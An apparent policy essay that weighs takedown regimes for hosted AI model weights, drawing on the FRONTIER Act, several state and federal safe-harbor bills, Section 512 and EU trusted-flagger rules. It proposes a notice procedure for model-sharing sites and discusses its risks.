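The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would give the US government stronger powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, or its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to PolicyRisk, a final order could last up to 90 days and be renewed, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. However,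 the power applies to developers, so it wouldn't cover a site that hosts somebody else's copy of a model.

A developer whose weights were stolen is the possible sender most like a film studio. It has lost something valuable, can pay lawyers, and has the original file to compare with a suspect copy. The FRONTIER Act would make it report the theft within 72 hours, but only to the Commerce Department, not to the sites where copies appear. To get those copies removed, it would have to rely on copyright, and its copyright in the weights is doubtful. Stolen weights are only part of the problem, since a developer that chose to publish its model has no reason to complain about copies.

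### Safe harbors in AI bills

Legislators have borrowed the term "safe harbor" for AI, and several bills offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for safety measures.

| Bill | Who gets protection | Conditions | How the developer loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, US Senate, 2025 | Developers, for errors when licensed professionals such as doctors use their products | Publish a model card and key design specifications | By failing to publish them |
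| SB 813, California, 2025 | Certified developers, in suits over injury or property damage | Pass review by an approved private body | By losing certification or causing harm through intentional misconduct |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Frontier developers, for the gravest harms | Publish safety protocols and transparency reports | By acting intentionally or recklessly |

In each case, a developer that loses the protection faces ordinary liability again. The *RISE Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, includes a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it, in the design specifications. It defines a model card as a public document on training data, testing, limitations and safeguards (Congress.wiki).

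The Californian bill would make certification a defence that the developer has to raise in court, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It stalled, and its backers planned to try again in several states in 2026, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license similar verification bodies. OpenAI supports the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), which covers harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). The Illinois bill also accepts a developer that agrees to follow EU safety rules or signs a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

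All three bills leave out Section 512's notice-and-takedown process. Section 512 protects a host from copyright liability if it acts on each notice, while the bills would protect developers mostly for completing documents and checks. A developer that ignored a specific warning about its model might be found reckless and lose the Illinois shield, but a court would decide that years later. None of the bills protects hosts or gives them any reason to remove a model.

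The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, proposes the opposite. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and would allow class actions. The two approaches could work together, because protection is worth more to a company that would otherwise face heavy liability, as hosts did in 1998. If a legislature grants that protection first, it has little left to offer companies in return for removal.

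### A notice procedure for a model-sharing site

The table sets out one possible procedure for a site that hosts weights, and marks which parts exist elsewhere.

| Part | Rule | Borrowed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | An organisation that a regulator has listed for one kind of harm | Listing and expertise from Article 22; independence from the AI industry from the FRONTIER Act's rules for verifiers | Public funding |
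| Evidence | The file's address and hash, test results, and a comparison with other available models | Address, signature and good-faith statement from Section 512 | Tests and comparison |
| Deadline | Stop downloads within 24 hours; final decision within 10 business days | A limit in hours from the terrorist content regulation and the Take It Down Act | A pause before the decision |
| Uploader's reply | An independent reviewer reads it and decides | Counter-notice from Section 512 | No automatic return after a reply, and no home address for the sender |
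| False notices | The sender pays for losses and may lose its listing | Damages from Section 512(f); suspension from Article 22 | Carelessness is enough |
| Known copies | Block identical files; have a person check altered ones | Duty on identical copies from the Take It Down Act | Sender must confirm each altered copy |
| The site's position | No liability for hosting or pausing a model if it follows the steps; a fine if it ignores a notice | Safe harbor from Section 512; fines from the terrorist content regulation | Both together, for weights |

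Suppose a listed cyber agency tests the hospital model on 50 break-in exercises. The model completes 30, while the best publicly available model completes 12. That gap is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the hospital model had completed only 15, the agency should not send a notice, because the difference could easily be luck and removing the model would take little away from attackers.

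The agency sends its notice on Monday morning, and the site stops downloads by Tuesday morning. If 500 people a day were downloading the model, another 500 now have it permanently, compared with about 20 under a one-hour limit. The shorter limit might be worth the strain on the site for a very popular model. Pausing downloads may also break software that fetches the model automatically.

The uploader replies on Thursday that hospitals use the model to find their own weak points. The reviewer can restore the model, remove it, or limit it to people who prove who they are. The last option might suit this model best. If he hasn't decided after 10 business days, the site restores the model. If the uploader never replies, the site deletes it. Most uploaders probably wouldn't reply. German hosts removed 10,562 items in 2025 under measures against terrorist content, and users complained about only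 42 of the removals. The reviewer should therefore read the evidence in every case.

The agency would have to keep some of that evidence secret, though the reviewer would still see all of it. If a public notice revealed that a model is unusually good at attacking hospitals, attackers would know which file to save, so the site should publish the notice only after the decision.

A closed list of approved senders keeps out the worst ones, such as the hate groups, oppressive governments and terrorists that Sag counts among those who have misused copyright notices. It also makes the threat of punishment more credible, because an agency that sends notices every month needs to keep its status, whereas a stranger with a false copyright claim can disappear. Tracing tools could find altered copies of the model, but they also flag unrelated models, so a person has to check the results.

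### Government control, rival developers and hosts abroad

A regulator that chooses who can send notices has considerable influence over which models the public may download. An independent reviewer helps only with notices that go through the formal procedure, and the German police show how easily officials can bypass such a procedure. A law should therefore bar listed bodies and government agencies from informally asking a site to remove a model, or at least make them eventually publish every such request. Even then, a government could list only bodies that share its views. Critics in Germany make this objection to Article 22 and call trusted flaggers an "opinion police". Foreign governments can also put pressure on listed bodies, as when the United States imposed sanctions on two activists from HateAid, a German trusted flagger.

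Large developers are a subtler danger. A company that sells access to its own model gains customers when a free rival disappears, and it employs many of the people who know how to test for dangerous abilities. A listed body could come to rely on that company's staff, tests or money. Article 22 requires independence only from platforms, so a rival AI company could still fund a listed body. The design needs a wider rule that also covers AI companies.

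The choice of comparison in the evidence also matters. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count a model's information as a catastrophic risk if people can find much the same information publicly, but it excludes other foundation models from that comparison. Under that test, a listed body could have a free model removed for help that a paid chatbot also gives. A fairer test would count what determined attackers actually get from the chatbot with its filters in place.

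Hosts abroad are the hardest to deal with, and the Dutch evaluators found that providers without a European base or representative are relatively difficult to reach. Large foreign companies are an exception. Of the 245 German orders, 203 went to hosts outside Germany, and nearly all of those hosts complied.

But a host may comply only locally. X withholds terrorist posts in the EU, and e-Enfance complains that some platforms block material in France and leave it up elsewhere. Local blocking reduces the harm of a post, because fewer of the victim's neighbours see it. It does very little to contain model weights, because one person who downloads the file in another country can share it with anyone where it is blocked.

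The experience of Australia's regulator, eSafety, with nudification services suggests that foreign operators withdraw under pressure and later return. A British company withdrew three of these services from Australia after an official warning, and they later relaunched under a new owner with some changes. When another provider didn't answer, eSafety gave it 14 days to comply and said it might order search engines to stop listing the site. A regulator could likewise have search engines delist a model-sharing site that ignores notices. This would hide the site from casual users, but people who already know its address could still download the model.
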